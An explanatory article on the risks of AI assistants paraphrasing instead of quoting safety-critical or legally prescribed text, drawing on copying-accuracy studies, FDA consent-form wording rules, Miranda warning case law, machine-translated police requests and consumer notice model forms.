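# When an AI assistant must quote rather than paraphrase safety-critical or legal text

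## Copying, paraphrasing and summarising by a language model

AI assistants often use documents to answer questions. For example, an assistant might look up a dose for a nurse in the hospital's guideline, or find the notice clause in a tenant's lease. It can then quote the document or paraphrase it. Most people prefer a paraphrase, but a fluent paraphrase of carefully worded text, such as a warning on a chemical product or a statutory notice, can do harm that nobody notices at the time.

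An AI assistant uses a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next.

### The basic terms, on an invented label

Suppose a bathroom descaler carries this label:

> Do not mix with bleach or with any product that contains bleach. Mixing releases a toxic gas. If you breathe in fumes, leave the room at once.

Verbatim pass-through means showing the user the passage's exact words, with nothing changed or silently cut. A paraphrase restates the passage in other words and is meant to keep all its content: "Keep this descaler away from bleach and from anything with bleach in it, because together they give off a poisonous gas. If you inhale any, get out of the room immediately." A summary is shorter and leaves content out on purpose: "Never use with bleach products: toxic gas." That summary is enough for somebody deciding what to pour into the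 bath, but it omits the instruction to leave the room, which somebody who is already coughing needs.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a restatement matches the content of its source, whether or not the source is true. If the manufacturer forgot to warn about a second dangerous chemical, a faithful restatement leaves out that warning too. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *VetScore*, their method for checking veterinary answers against the excerpts they cite. They told their expert annotators to judge whether the excerpt supported a claim and to ignore whether the claim was correct.

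A restatement can depart from its source by omission, by addition or by change of meaning.

| Restatement of the label | Departure | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not mix with bleach. Mixing releases a toxic gas." | Omission | The owner of a mould spray that contains bleach gets no warning about it |
| "Do not mix with bleach or bleach products. Other cleaners are fine." | Addition | The user has a permission that the manufacturer never gave |
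| "Try to avoid mixing with bleach or bleach products." | Change of meaning | A prohibition has become advice |

The categories overlap at the edges. Drop the single word "not" from the label and the omission reverses the instruction.

### Why a copy is still new text

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually the token with the highest score or one close to it. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. When asked for an exact copy, the model still generates every token this way, although having the source passage in its input makes the correct next token very likely.

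Very likely, five hundred times in a row, is less safe than it sounds. Suppose the model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999. The chance that a 500-token passage, roughly a page, comes out exact is

0.9999^500 ≈ 0.951,

so about one copy in twenty contains an error. With a probability of 0.999 per token, only 61% of copies are exact. To get 99% of such pages right, the model could afford about one slip in every 50,000 tokens.

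Contrary to the assumptions behind the sum, some tokens are harder to copy than others, and errors are not independent. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between the scores of the correct source token and the highest-scoring alternative. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the correct token usually scored far higher, and errors clustered at the few positions where the gap was close to zero. At one such position, while copying a random key, the model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". In another case, when asked for the full description of a laboratory procedure, the model stopped after the first sentence and omitted the next, which described what happened to the control cells.

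Stopping a quotation early is the more worrying of the two for legal and safety text, because exceptions and conditions often sit in the sentence after the rule. Every quoted word is correct, so the reader has no reason to suspect a gap. A program that only checks whether the quotation appears in the source will also pass it.

### How reliably current models copy

The best models are now very good at copying short quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of American heart and diabetes guidelines, asked them 222 clinical questions, and told them to attach a short verbatim quote to each clinical claim. Every quote from claude-opus-5 and gemini-3.8-flash passed a check against the source that ignored case and formatting and allowed marked ellipses. Eleven of the fourteen models scored above 94%, but the smaller claude-haiku-4.5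 scored 69%. The veterinary test by Kartáč and colleagues used somewhat older models and excerpts of about 128 characters. Exact matches ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, but Mistral Small 4 made up all or part of more than 14% of its excerpts.

Language models copy longer passages less reliably. On the copying benchmark of Zhang, Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 99% of random key strings exactly, but only 77% of passages from scientific articles and 56% of contract clauses. The contract task also required the model to find the right clauses, keep their headings and numbering, and return everything in a structured data format, so some failures may be misplaced boundaries or formatting errors with every word of the clause intact. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, improved from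 19% to 99% on contracts after training on examples of the task, which suggests that selecting the right text and stopping in the right place was harder than reproducing the words. Either kind of error is still a problem for a user who needs the whole clause.

A model's accuracy in copying a short text also predicts little about its accuracy with a long one. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), several models copied lists of 100 numbers into program code almost perfectly, but no model copied a list of 300 or 500 numbers perfectly in any run.

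How models find their place in the source may partly explain their copying errors. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that a model largely looks for a spot in the input where the last few tokens match what it has just written, then continues from there, rather than simply counting its way through the source. This works well when every stretch of text is unique but badly when the text repeats, because several spots then match. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed often on long, highly repetitive strings of two symbols, and accuracy fell as the strings grew longer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Copying Under Repetition* that frontier models copied random text almost flawlessly but overran or cut short long runs of a single letter. Given 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 variously wrote far too many, stopped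 early or returned nothing.

Neither result gives an error rate for ordinary prose, and a lease is far less repetitive than 300 identical letters. But contracts and dosing tables do repeat near-identical phrases ("the Seller shall", "the Buyer shall"), and a model that finds its place by matching text could plausibly jump from one clause to a similar one.

Errors also build up when text goes through a model more than once. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had nineteen models edit working documents and then undo each edit, which should have restored the original. After twenty steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost about a quarter of the content on average. The edits were demanding, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again, so the figure should not be used to estimate losses from plain copying. The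 result is still relevant to an organisation that has one model condense a policy, another translate it and a third lay it out for a phone screen, because each model rewrites the policy.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most assistants that answer from an organisation's documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Beforehand, software cuts the documents into chunks and indexes them by their words, by a numerical representation of their meaning, or by both. When a user asks a question, the system adds the closest chunks to the model's input alongside the question. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), for example, cut research papers into chunks of 500 to 5,000 characters and took the five best matches for each query.

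The source's wording can be lost during retrieval or writing. Retrieval may return a rule but miss the chunk containing its exception. When writing, the model may still make claims that the chunks don't support, partly because, as Recski and colleagues note, it can override the retrieved text with what it learned in training. Their own system instead answers by selecting passages from the source and writes no new text. In a related design, deterministic quoting, the model only points to a passage, and ordinary software copies it from the stored source.

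An exact quotation may not support everything in the claim it accompanies. In the guideline study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, claude-opus-5 attached a verbatim quote to 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37% of them. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quote beside it gave only the dose and purpose, not the starting week. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the sections that claude-opus-5 had read. When the researchers had another model search those sections, the share of claims with full support rose to 85%. A reader who sees an accurate quotation beside a claim may well assume that the quotation supports the whole claim.

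### The price of rewording and the price of quoting

Rewording can change what a text requires of people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues counted gaps between claims and the quotations behind them. In some, a recommendation had become stronger, as when "should" becomes "must", or advice for one group of patients had been extended to all patients. These gaps were far rarer than plain additions, but they are easy to miss because the sentence stays fluent and on topic. In *SafeLLM*, a study of assistants that answer from British hospital guidelines, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) write that a small inaccuracy in the wording of doses, contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) or the criteria for calling in senior help may affect a patient.

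The most easily measured drawback of quoting is length. When Ive and colleagues had a model choose whole lines from short acute-care guidelines, the answers recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers but averaged 109 words, compared with 39 for the references. On much longer national guidelines, one model's selections averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers, and a doctor at a bedside may not read that much.

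The difficulty of a text is harder to measure. Suppose the descaler's label had read "Incompatible with hypochlorites; liberates toxic gas on contact." An assistant that repeats this sentence to someone holding a bottle of bleach has quoted it accurately, but the warning is no use to a person who doesn't know that hypochlorite is the active ingredient in household bleach. The assistant should often add an explanation, but the explanation is a paraphrase, with all the risks of one, and is probably the part the person will act on.

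### Three reasons why exact words can matter

Legislatures and regulators sometimes prescribe the wording of a notice. An exact-wording rule allows only the prescribed words, so even a clearer paraphrase breaks it. An equivalent-wording rule allows any words that convey the required content. A safe harbour provides a model text that protects its user from liability. Other wording may also be lawful, but whoever uses it gives up that protection. Whether an assistant must quote a notice therefore depends on which kind of rule governs it.

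In other cases no law fixes the wording, but a small change to it can have serious effects. One wrong character makes a password useless, and a misplaced decimal point can multiply a dose by ten. Usually only a few elements need to be preserved, such as the number and its unit, the word "not", the condition and the time limit. A paraphrase that keeps all of them may be as safe as the original, and it is safer for a reader who is confused by the word "hypochlorites". A password must be copied exactly because every character is such an element.

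The remaining reason to quote is that it helps a company prove it gave an adequate warning. Suppose a customer asks the manufacturer's assistant about the descaler, mixes it with bleach anyway, and sues. If the assistant showed the label, the company has to produce the version then in force and a record that it appeared on the screen. If the assistant paraphrased the label, the company needs a saved copy of that particular answer, because another customer with the same question may have read something different. Good logs can provide that copy, but they don't settle whether the paraphrase was an adequate warning. With the label, the company's lawyers could consider that question before the product was sold.

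## The clinical-trial consent form: one fixed sentence group inside a flexible document

Before joining a clinical trial, a person normally reads and signs a consent form, which explains what the researchers will do, what could go wrong and that anyone is free to refuse. In the United States the researchers, or the company that sponsors the trial, write most of the form in their own words. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee set up to protect research participants, must approve it. But many of these forms must contain four sentences that neither the researchers nor the IRB may change.

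The sentences come from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 50.25(c), and concern ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials that the National Institutes of Health maintains. The first says that a description of the trial will be available there, as US law requires. The second reads, "This Web site will not include information that can identify you." The third reads, "At most, the Web site will include a summary of the results." The fourth says that participants can search the site at any time.

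### Why the FDA refused to let researchers write their own version

In a 2007 statute, Congress directed the government to require a statement that trial information has been or will be submitted to the register, but did not ask for exact wording. The FDA chose to prescribe the wording itself. It published a draft in December 2009, received 68 comments, and answered them in *Informed Consent Elements* (2011), the notice announcing the final rule.

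Many commenters wanted the FDA to prescribe the message and leave the words to them. They hoped to adapt the text to the local community, the people they were recruiting, the type of study, or privacy concerns in other countries. One pointed out that the FDA's other consent requirements already prescribed the message but not the words.

The FDA refused. Its best evidence was the simpler versions of the draft that some commenters had offered, which gave very different messages and were often inaccurate. The commenters included IRBs, research hospitals, drug and device companies and health care lawyers, so they had experience with consent forms. The FDA concluded that participants in different trials would receive "vastly different messages" if each sponsor wrote its own statement.

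This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the FDA did not say in its answer how many versions were inaccurate, and the commenters were rewriting a draft that was itself hard to read. Some of them had also misunderstood which trials must register and what participants need to be told about registration. They might have done better with the clearer final text. Still, a writer who misunderstands the law behind a sentence can produce a fluent but wrong paraphrase, and so can a language model.

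The FDA's other reason was that reviewers can check fixed text easily, because an IRB only has to look for the four sentences. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Informed Consent Elements, 21 CFR § 50.25(c)* (2012), a guide for small businesses, adds that word-for-word copying spares everyone an "individual analysis" of what is appropriate to include. Even if a language model paraphrased the statement accurately every time, somebody would still have to read each version to confirm that, whereas a simple program can search a thousand forms for the fixed text.

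The rule fixes the wording of a notice about a website, while the same form might warn of serious injury or death in words that the researchers chose. One text can serve for the notice because the message about the register is the same for every trial under the rule. Risks vary too much for a single text, since those of a cancer drug and a heart valve have little in common. An assistant therefore can't judge whether the law has fixed a passage's wording by how serious the dangers it describes are.

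### What a friendlier version would lose

Suppose an assistant turned the statement into this:

> You'll be able to read about this trial and its results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Don't worry, your personal details will stay private.

The assistant's version sounds kinder than the official text, but it adds two promises. It leads participants to expect results, although the FDA wrote "At most" so that they would not expect results to appear in every case. It also extends the sentence about identity from the website to personal details in general, even though another part of the same form must state that the FDA may inspect participants' records.

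The importance of other words in the statement is less obvious. The FDA preferred "will be available" because it reasonably covers people who join either before or after the trial is on the register. "As required by U.S. Law" is accurate because the statement appears only in forms for trials that the law requires sponsors to register. A model that rewrites the passage has none of this reasoning in its input unless someone also supplies the notice.

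### Simplify the text before fixing it

The FDA agreed with the commenters that its draft was too hard. Some had measured it at about grade 18 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs. Grade 18 corresponds to postgraduate study, and many commenters recommended grade 8. The formula is

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

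Long sentences and long words raise the grade. The FDA, with help from its risk communication specialists, replaced "data bank" and "registry" with "Web site" and removed phrases that meant something only to sponsors, such as "at the appropriate and required time". The final version scored 7.2.

The formula can't detect a change of meaning. The sentence about results has 12 words and 16 syllables, which gives a grade of 4.8. Without "At most" it has 10 words and 14 syllables, and the grade is still 4.8, even though the sentence now makes a promise instead of setting a limit. A developer who asks a model to simplify a consent form to grade 6 and then checks only the score could easily miss that a qualifier was dropped. A low grade also doesn't prove that participants understand the text.

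It was important that the FDA revised the 2009 draft before making the wording mandatory. Otherwise, every sponsor would have had to give participants postgraduate prose, and copying it faithfully would have made the forms harder to read. Mandatory wording is also slow to correct. One commenter suggested issuing guidance, which is easier to change than a regulation, but the FDA replied that the statute required a regulation. When others worried that the website's address might change, the FDA said it could amend the rule.

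### Quote the fixed text, then explain it

An IRB can't modify or delete the statement, but the researchers, the sponsor or the IRB may add to it and put the statement wherever in the form they think best. The FDA's *Informed Consent* (2023), its general guidance on consent, gives the example of a trial of a new medical device, where the form could add that information about the trial might not become public until after the FDA clears or approves the device. Without that addition, even an exact copy of the statement could lead a participant who searches the register and finds nothing to think that the form was wrong or that the researchers were hiding something.

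An organisation with an AI assistant could follow the FDA's approach. It would simplify the text and make its wording final before any user asks a question. The assistant would then quote the stored text and explain it separately, so that the user can see which words are official. If a participant asks whether her own test results will be on the website, the assistant can quote the second and third sentences and explain that the register holds results for groups of participants.

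Translation complicates the third step. The FDA allows translation, and its guidance says that an IRB should require a translated form when researchers expect participants who don't speak English. But the FDA supplies no official translations, so the wording in Spanish or Vietnamese depends on a translator's judgment and the IRB's check. The FDA also warned in 2011 against routinely using on-the-spot translation in place of a written one. An assistant asked a question in Spanish should therefore show the translation in the approved form, if there is one, and avoid making a new translation for each user.

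Including the statement in the wrong form is also an error. The rule covers "applicable clinical trials", which are, broadly, controlled trials of drugs after phase 1 (the first, small safety studies in people) and controlled trials of devices, apart from small feasibility studies. The FDA tells researchers to leave the statement out of other forms. Sponsors and investigators must determine which trials qualify, and an assistant that drafts forms needs their answer before it inserts the text. If an IRB waives the signed form, participants must still receive the statement, in the spoken presentation or in any written information that the IRB requires. The statement is also required in a parent's permission form, but not in a child's own agreement to take part.

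Even the official text exists in slightly different versions. The 2011 notice and the FDA's web page on the register begin the site's address with "http", while the FDA's 2023 guidance uses "https". The extra letter is harmless to participants, but a program that compares characters would reject one version or the other, so whoever sets it up has to choose a reference copy and decide whether such differences count.

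### The rest of the form: required content, free wording

For most of the form, the law specifies what to tell people but not the exact words, as equivalent-wording rules do. FDA regulations require, among other things, a description of the procedures, foreseeable risks, expected benefits and alternatives, in language the participant can understand. Copying text word for word can be a mistake here, because the FDA warns that long, complex and legalistic forms may overwhelm people and stop them reading to the end. It expects IRBs to ensure that researchers explain technical terms or replace them with common ones.

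Courts have taken a similar approach to ordinary medical treatment. In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), a surgeon operated on a young man's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The patient became paralysed soon afterwards. The US federal appeals court in Washington held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding on the treatment. Many US states follow this standard, while others still judge disclosure by what doctors customarily tell patients.

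The UK Supreme Court went a little further in 2015, in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board. Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her. The shoulders got stuck, and her son was deprived of oxygen and has severe disabilities. The court adopted much the same reasonable-person test and added that a doctor must also disclose a risk that this particular patient would consider significant, if the doctor knows or ought to know it. It also said that doctors can't meet the duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely collecting signatures.

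Clinical research has its own regulations, but the two cases help explain why nobody has written a standard risk warning that suits everyone. A small chance of numb fingertips may hardly matter to one patient, but numbness could end a violinist's career. An assistant that could only quote the consent form might never explain that the "neuropathy" on page nine could affect the violinist's playing. This explanation is useful, but the assistant should also show the passage itself.

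Once the IRB approves the form, researchers must use the approved version. Later revisions need approval before use unless they remove an immediate hazard to participants, but corrections to spelling or telephone numbers need no formal review. An assistant may therefore reword a paragraph on side effects freely while helping a researcher draft the form. Once the form is in use, that paragraph has a status much closer to that of the four fixed sentences, even though no law prescribed its wording.

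It is less clear what an assistant may tell a prospective participant in a live conversation. The FDA says that an IRB must review any information that participants receive to read and discuss as part of giving consent. It also wants a knowledgeable person to talk with them and answer questions, and no IRB can approve the wording of every spoken answer in advance. A chatbot's reply answers a question, but it is also text that the participant reads. A careful research team would consult its IRB before using a chatbot this way, as the FDA advises for other alternatives to the paper form and face-to-face interview. Quoting the approved paragraph beside each explanation would at least let the participant, and later the IRB, compare the two.

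### Where the law asks for a summary

The Common Rule, the US government's regulation on research that federal agencies conduct or support, requires researchers to open the consent form with a "concise and focused" account of the key information. Under 45 CFR 46.116(a)(5)(i), this is the information most likely to help somebody understand the reasons for and against taking part. Researchers have to select it and leave the rest out of the opening, so copying the whole form to the front doesn't meet the requirement.

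The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), have issued draft guidance on choosing what goes in the key information section. It recommends a section of no more than a few pages in most cases. The section can omit topics the law requires if the rest of the form covers them. The draft suggests asking patient groups or prospective participants which topics they consider key, and using page numbers or hyperlinks to connect the section to the full text. An assistant's summary could likewise link each point to the approved passage behind it.

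The guidance is not yet final. The two agencies issued the draft in March 2024 and altered part of it in February 2025, and the FDA lists the final version among the documents it anticipates for 2026–2027. The requirement is already in force under the Common Rule. The FDA proposed identical language for its own regulations in September 2022, and RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency planned to publish a final harmonising rule. The FDA had not done so as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A federally funded drug trial must therefore open its consent form with key information, but a company's trial of the same drug without federal support may have no federal duty to do so.

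HHS may also revise the Common Rule to simplify it and reduce the burden on researchers and IRBs, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The statement's examples of likely changes don't include the key-information section.

### Consent forms written by language models

In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), Qiming Shi and colleagues had Mistral 8x22B, an open model, write these opening key information sections from four trial protocols at UMass Chan Medical School. Eight evaluators, including clinical researchers and health informaticians, compared the results with the human-written sections. The model's text was only slightly easier to read by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, at grade 7.95 compared with 8.38. But on a checklist of desirable features, it scored 91% for understandability, while the human versions scored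 67%.

The evaluators found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a comparison of four protocols could detect only a large difference. Professionals assigned the understandability score using a checklist, so it doesn't measure whether a prospective participant would understand the risks.

Michael Waters came closer to measuring comprehension in *AI Meets Informed Consent*, also from 2025. Waters used GPT-4 to summarise consent forms from cancer trials, both in one pass and in several steps. Both methods made the text easier to read, and the stepwise summaries were more accurate and complete. In a survey about one trial, more than 80% of respondents said the material improved their understanding. But people can feel better informed after reading a clear summary that omits a serious risk, so we can infer little from this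 figure about what they missed.

*InformGen*, a 2025 study by Zifeng Wang and colleagues, reports more sobering error rates. The researchers built a drafting system and a benchmark of protocols and consent forms from 900 trials. GPT-4o alone was between 57% and 82% factually accurate, while their system exceeded 90% when people corrected its drafts. The system also complied almost perfectly with 18 rules drawn from FDA guidelines, so a form can cover the required topics and still contain factual errors about the trial. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

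None of the three studies reports a word-for-word check of mandatory text among its main results. Such a check would be easy to run for the ClinicalTrials.gov statement. Researchers could give a model protocols from trials that the rule covers and trials that it doesn't, ask for complete consent forms at an eighth-grade reading level, and have a program search for the four sentences. The best current models copy short passages well enough that they would probably pass if told to insert the statement. A more informative test would check whether they omit it from forms where it doesn't belong and keep its wording unchanged when told to simplify everything else.

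## Police warnings and consumer notices: when equivalent wording is enough

US police may explain a suspect's constitutional rights in their own words, whereas US clinical researchers must copy the required four sentences about ClinicalTrials.gov exactly. Under Miranda v. Arizona, a 1966 decision of the US Supreme Court, officers who want to question people in custody must first warn them that they may stay silent, that anything they say can be evidence in court, that they have the right to a lawyer's presence, and that they can have a free lawyer before any questioning if they can't afford one. If officers leave these warnings out, prosecutors generally can't use the answers to prove their case. The Court supplied wording but said it would also accept a "fully effective equivalent", and defendants have argued ever since about what counts as one.

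### Three disputed warnings

In California in 1978, a sergeant told Randall Prysock, a minor under arrest for murder, that he could talk to a lawyer before questioning and have the lawyer present throughout. The sergeant then discussed Prysock's right to have his parents present, and only afterwards mentioned a lawyer "appointed to represent you at no cost to yourself". He never said that this free lawyer was available before questioning. A California appeal court overturned the convictions for that reason, but the US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *California v. Prysock* (1981). It said that Miranda required no "talismanic incantation", and that nothing in the warning suggested the free lawyer would be available later than any other lawyer.

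Justice Stevens and two colleagues dissented. Stevens wrote that judges normally appoint lawyers, so a boy could easily have thought the sergeant meant a free lawyer at trial. In his view, a warning fails if the suspect has to choose between reasonable interpretations. Prysock's mother had asked whether her son could still have a lawyer later if he talked now. The majority took her question as proof that she knew he could have one at the interview, but Stevens pointed out that she and the sergeant had afterwards talked about whether to *hire* a lawyer.

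The Indiana police form in *Duckworth v. Eagan* (1989) gave all the required information, including that Gary Eagan had the right to a lawyer's advice and presence, before and during questioning, even if he couldn't pay. But it added, "We have no way of giving you a lawyer", and promised him one "if and when you go to court". Five justices accepted the form because the addition accurately described Indiana procedure and answered a question that suspects often ask. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, said it would lead a suspect to expect no lawyer until some unknown time after the questioning. The law professor Yale Kamisar also called the wording confusing and misleading in an article named after the case, *Duckworth v. Eagan* (1989). An AI assistant that adds a note on how things work in practice could cause the same problem, even if the note is accurate.

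The Tampa police form stated that Kevin Powell had "the right to talk to a lawyer before answering any of our questions" and that he could use any of his rights "at any time you want during this interview". It didn't state that a lawyer could be present during the questioning. The majority in *Florida v. Powell* (2010) thought the two sentences together made that clear enough, since no reasonable suspect would expect to have to leave the room between questions to consult his lawyer. Stevens, dissenting again, found that the form "entirely omitted an essential element" of Powell's rights. He read the first sentence as offering a single consultation before the interview, and thought the second could hardly extend to a right that the form had never stated.

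The majority praised the FBI's version, which includes the sentence "You have the right to have a lawyer with you during questioning," but declined to require that sentence. Its test is whether the warnings, read as a whole, reasonably convey the rights. A judge applies this test years later to decide whether a jury may hear a confession, so a warning can pass it and still be a bad model for new warnings. The justices said the Tampa text was not the clearest possible.

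### Why police still read from a card

No wording was compulsory for Miranda warnings, so local agencies wrote their own. Rogers, Harrison and colleagues collected 560 different English-language warnings for *An Analysis of Miranda Warnings and Waivers* (2006), mostly from county sheriffs and public defenders. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, the easiest needed less than three years of schooling and the hardest a postgraduate education. The sentence telling suspects that they can assert their rights at any time was, on average, six grades harder than the one about the right to silence. Fewer than a third of the warnings said directly that the lawyer would be free of charge. Most agencies didn't reply, and those that did served larger and richer counties, so the percentages may not hold nationally, though the national range of difficulty must be at least as wide as the range in the sample.

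The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Miranda Warnings* reports a later count by Rogers's group, which found 866 versions of the warning in 945 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 408 words. *The Comprehensibility and Content of Juvenile Miranda Warnings*, by Rogers, Hazelwood and colleagues, found that warnings for juveniles varied even more in length, from 52 to 526 words.

Some variations change the meaning. Rogers and Drogin (2015) note in *Miranda Rights and Wrongs* that officers in about a quarter of jurisdictions tell suspects they may stay silent *until* they have a lawyer. The word "until" suggests that the suspect will have to talk eventually.

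Clearer wording would help only up to a point. Rogers and Drogin report that people who hear a typical warning of 125 to 175 words, even college students, usually take in less than half of it. Nearly everyone can recite "you have the right to remain silent", yet 31% of defendants in one study believed that prosecutors could use their silence as evidence against them. Researchers gave defendants five differently worded warnings and tested their recall after each, but the defendants had as many misconceptions overall at the end as at the start. New Hampshire's highest court tried to correct such beliefs in a model warning for juveniles, but the warning grew to more than 400 words, a length few frightened teenagers will follow.

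Reading the warning from a card therefore helps the prosecution's case more than the suspect's understanding. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, filed in Powell's case, supported Florida and argued that the Constitution required no fixed script. It also said that every federal agency's standard form mentions the right to a lawyer during questioning, and it advised local police to copy these forms because conventional text provides a "safe harbor" from challenge. Police gain little by changing the wording, since any adequate version has to offer the suspect the same choices and is therefore unlikely to produce more confessions. New wording also gives defence lawyers something to challenge.

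Powell answered the officers' questions in August 2004, and the argument over a few words on a form lasted until February 2010. When his case was before Florida's Supreme Court, three justices urged the state to produce a standard form. California already had a standard card, which a state commission distributes to every agency and which courts have repeatedly upheld. Devallis Rutledge, a former officer and veteran prosecutor, reprinted the card in Police Magazine's *Miranda Wording* (2010) and warned against adding to the warnings. Some agencies had been wrongly telling juveniles that Miranda entitled them to consult their parents before talking.

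A language model that explained the rights in new words to each suspect could produce more versions in an afternoon than Rogers found in the whole country. Many of them might be better than the Tampa form, but the police could not rely on an earlier court ruling for any of them.

### Machine translation at the roadside

A warning card in English doesn't help a suspect who doesn't speak English, so some officers have used Google Translate. Most of the court rulings on this concern consent to search a car. The law doesn't prescribe wording for that request, but prosecutors who rely on consent must prove that the driver gave it freely and understood what the officer was asking.

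In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Omar Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. The trooper recalled typing "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" The app translates the first as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translated back into English as "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora answered "Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes", and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. One of two professional interpreters who testified counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. Nobody had kept a record of what the trooper typed or what the app displayed, so the federal district court couldn't tell which question Cruz-Zamora had said "yes" to. It excluded the drugs from evidence. The court thought that an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but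 not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search.

A federal court in Texas had ruled against a driver in 2017 over similar wording. He had first heard the request in English and had opened the trunk, which suggested that he understood. In 2021 a Pennsylvania federal court sided with the driver on consent, in a ruling excerpted in *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*. The app had turned the trooper's question into a statement that he would "like to search", which the court considered more coercive than a request. The court said an app that usually works wasn't good enough because it "need only fail once". The judge upheld the search on other grounds, but described an accurately translated consent form that the driver reads and signs as the apparent gold standard.

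In July 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky upheld a search in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*. A trooper had shown the driver translated questions on a screen, and the driver nodded when asked for permission to search. The defence produced screenshots in which Google Translate had turned "search" into a Spanish word for "register". The judges found no evidence of such an error in this conversation and said the driver hadn't seemed confused. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

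These courts disagree less than their results suggest. The prosecution lost in Kansas partly because no record of the questions existed, while the driver lost in Kentucky because he couldn't show that the app had made a mistake. A saved copy of the English and Spanish text would have helped in both cases, though someone would still have had to check the translation carefully. The Pennsylvania prosecutors offered no evidence that *registrar*, the verb the app had chosen, meant "to search". It is an ordinary Spanish verb for a police search, although it also means "to register". Machine-translating the text back into English, as in Kansas, can expose a bad translation, but it can also make a correct one look wrong.

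Explaining more in the wrong language doesn't solve the problem either. In *Ajay v. State*, a January 2026 Nevada Supreme Court case that didn't involve machine translation, a Reno detective questioned Ajay Ajay seven months after he arrived from rural India. Ajay said his English was poor and asked to speak Hindi. The detective kept explaining in English, once holding up a tissue box to represent the attorney Ajay could have for free. Each time, the detective continued until Ajay said he understood. The court thought the tissue box had probably confused Ajay further, ruled that he had needed an interpreter, and reversed his conviction. An assistant that rewords an explanation until the user says "OK" could be making the same mistake as the detective.

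A group of American court interpreters has started translating Miranda warnings in advance. Pavlenko and Palma (2026), in *Miranda Warnings Translations*, describe how certified interpreters each translate the same English warning. The project leaders remove the names, compare the versions, and work out a final text with the team, which then records it. The free library covers eight languages so far, including Arabic, Haitian Creole and Amharic, and the Orlando police decided to adopt it in June 2026.

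Pavlenko's earlier study of 460 court opinions found that in 36% of the cases officers had given the warning only in English to suspects with limited English. One Spanish version of the warning replaced the right to remain silent with a meaningless phrase about taking off caution. An assistant on an officer's phone could recognise the suspect's language and play the recording, so it would have no reason to translate the warning itself.

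### Model forms in consumer law

Consumer regulators often write model notices for businesses to use. A US debt collector must send the consumer a validation notice, which identifies the debt and explains how to dispute it. Regulation F, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect in November 2021, provides a model notice called Form B-1. A collector who uses the form meets the rule's content and layout requirements. The collector can omit the optional parts or make other changes and still meet them, as long as the notice stays "substantially similar" to the form. For example, when writing to the executor of a consumer who has died, the collector may replace "you" with the consumer's name.

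Collectors may also write their own notice, but if a consumer sues, they have to defend every sentence of it. A consumer who wins can recover any losses, up to $1,000 in additional damages, and legal fees. Similarly, the CFPB treats the Spanish version on its website as complete and accurate, but a collector who commissions another translation has to make sure that it is.

The form's distinction between calling and writing is easy to lose in a paraphrase. The consumer can dispute the debt either way by a certain date, but the collector has to stop collecting the disputed amount only if she *writes* by that date. The pause lasts until the collector sends information showing that she owes that amount. Suppose she photographs the letter and asks an assistant what to do. If it tells her, "Contact them by the 28th and they'll have to stop chasing you," and she phones, she won't get the pause it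 promised.

Regulation Z, the CFPB's rule on credit disclosures, combines fixed and flexible wording in a single line. For an ordinary loan, the lender must use the term "annual percentage rate" and briefly describe it. The rule gives "the cost of your credit as a yearly rate" as an example, but the lender can word the description differently. A model asked for plainer English might well replace the official term with "interest rate". That would break the rule and could mislead the borrower, because the annual percentage rate usually includes some fees as well as interest.

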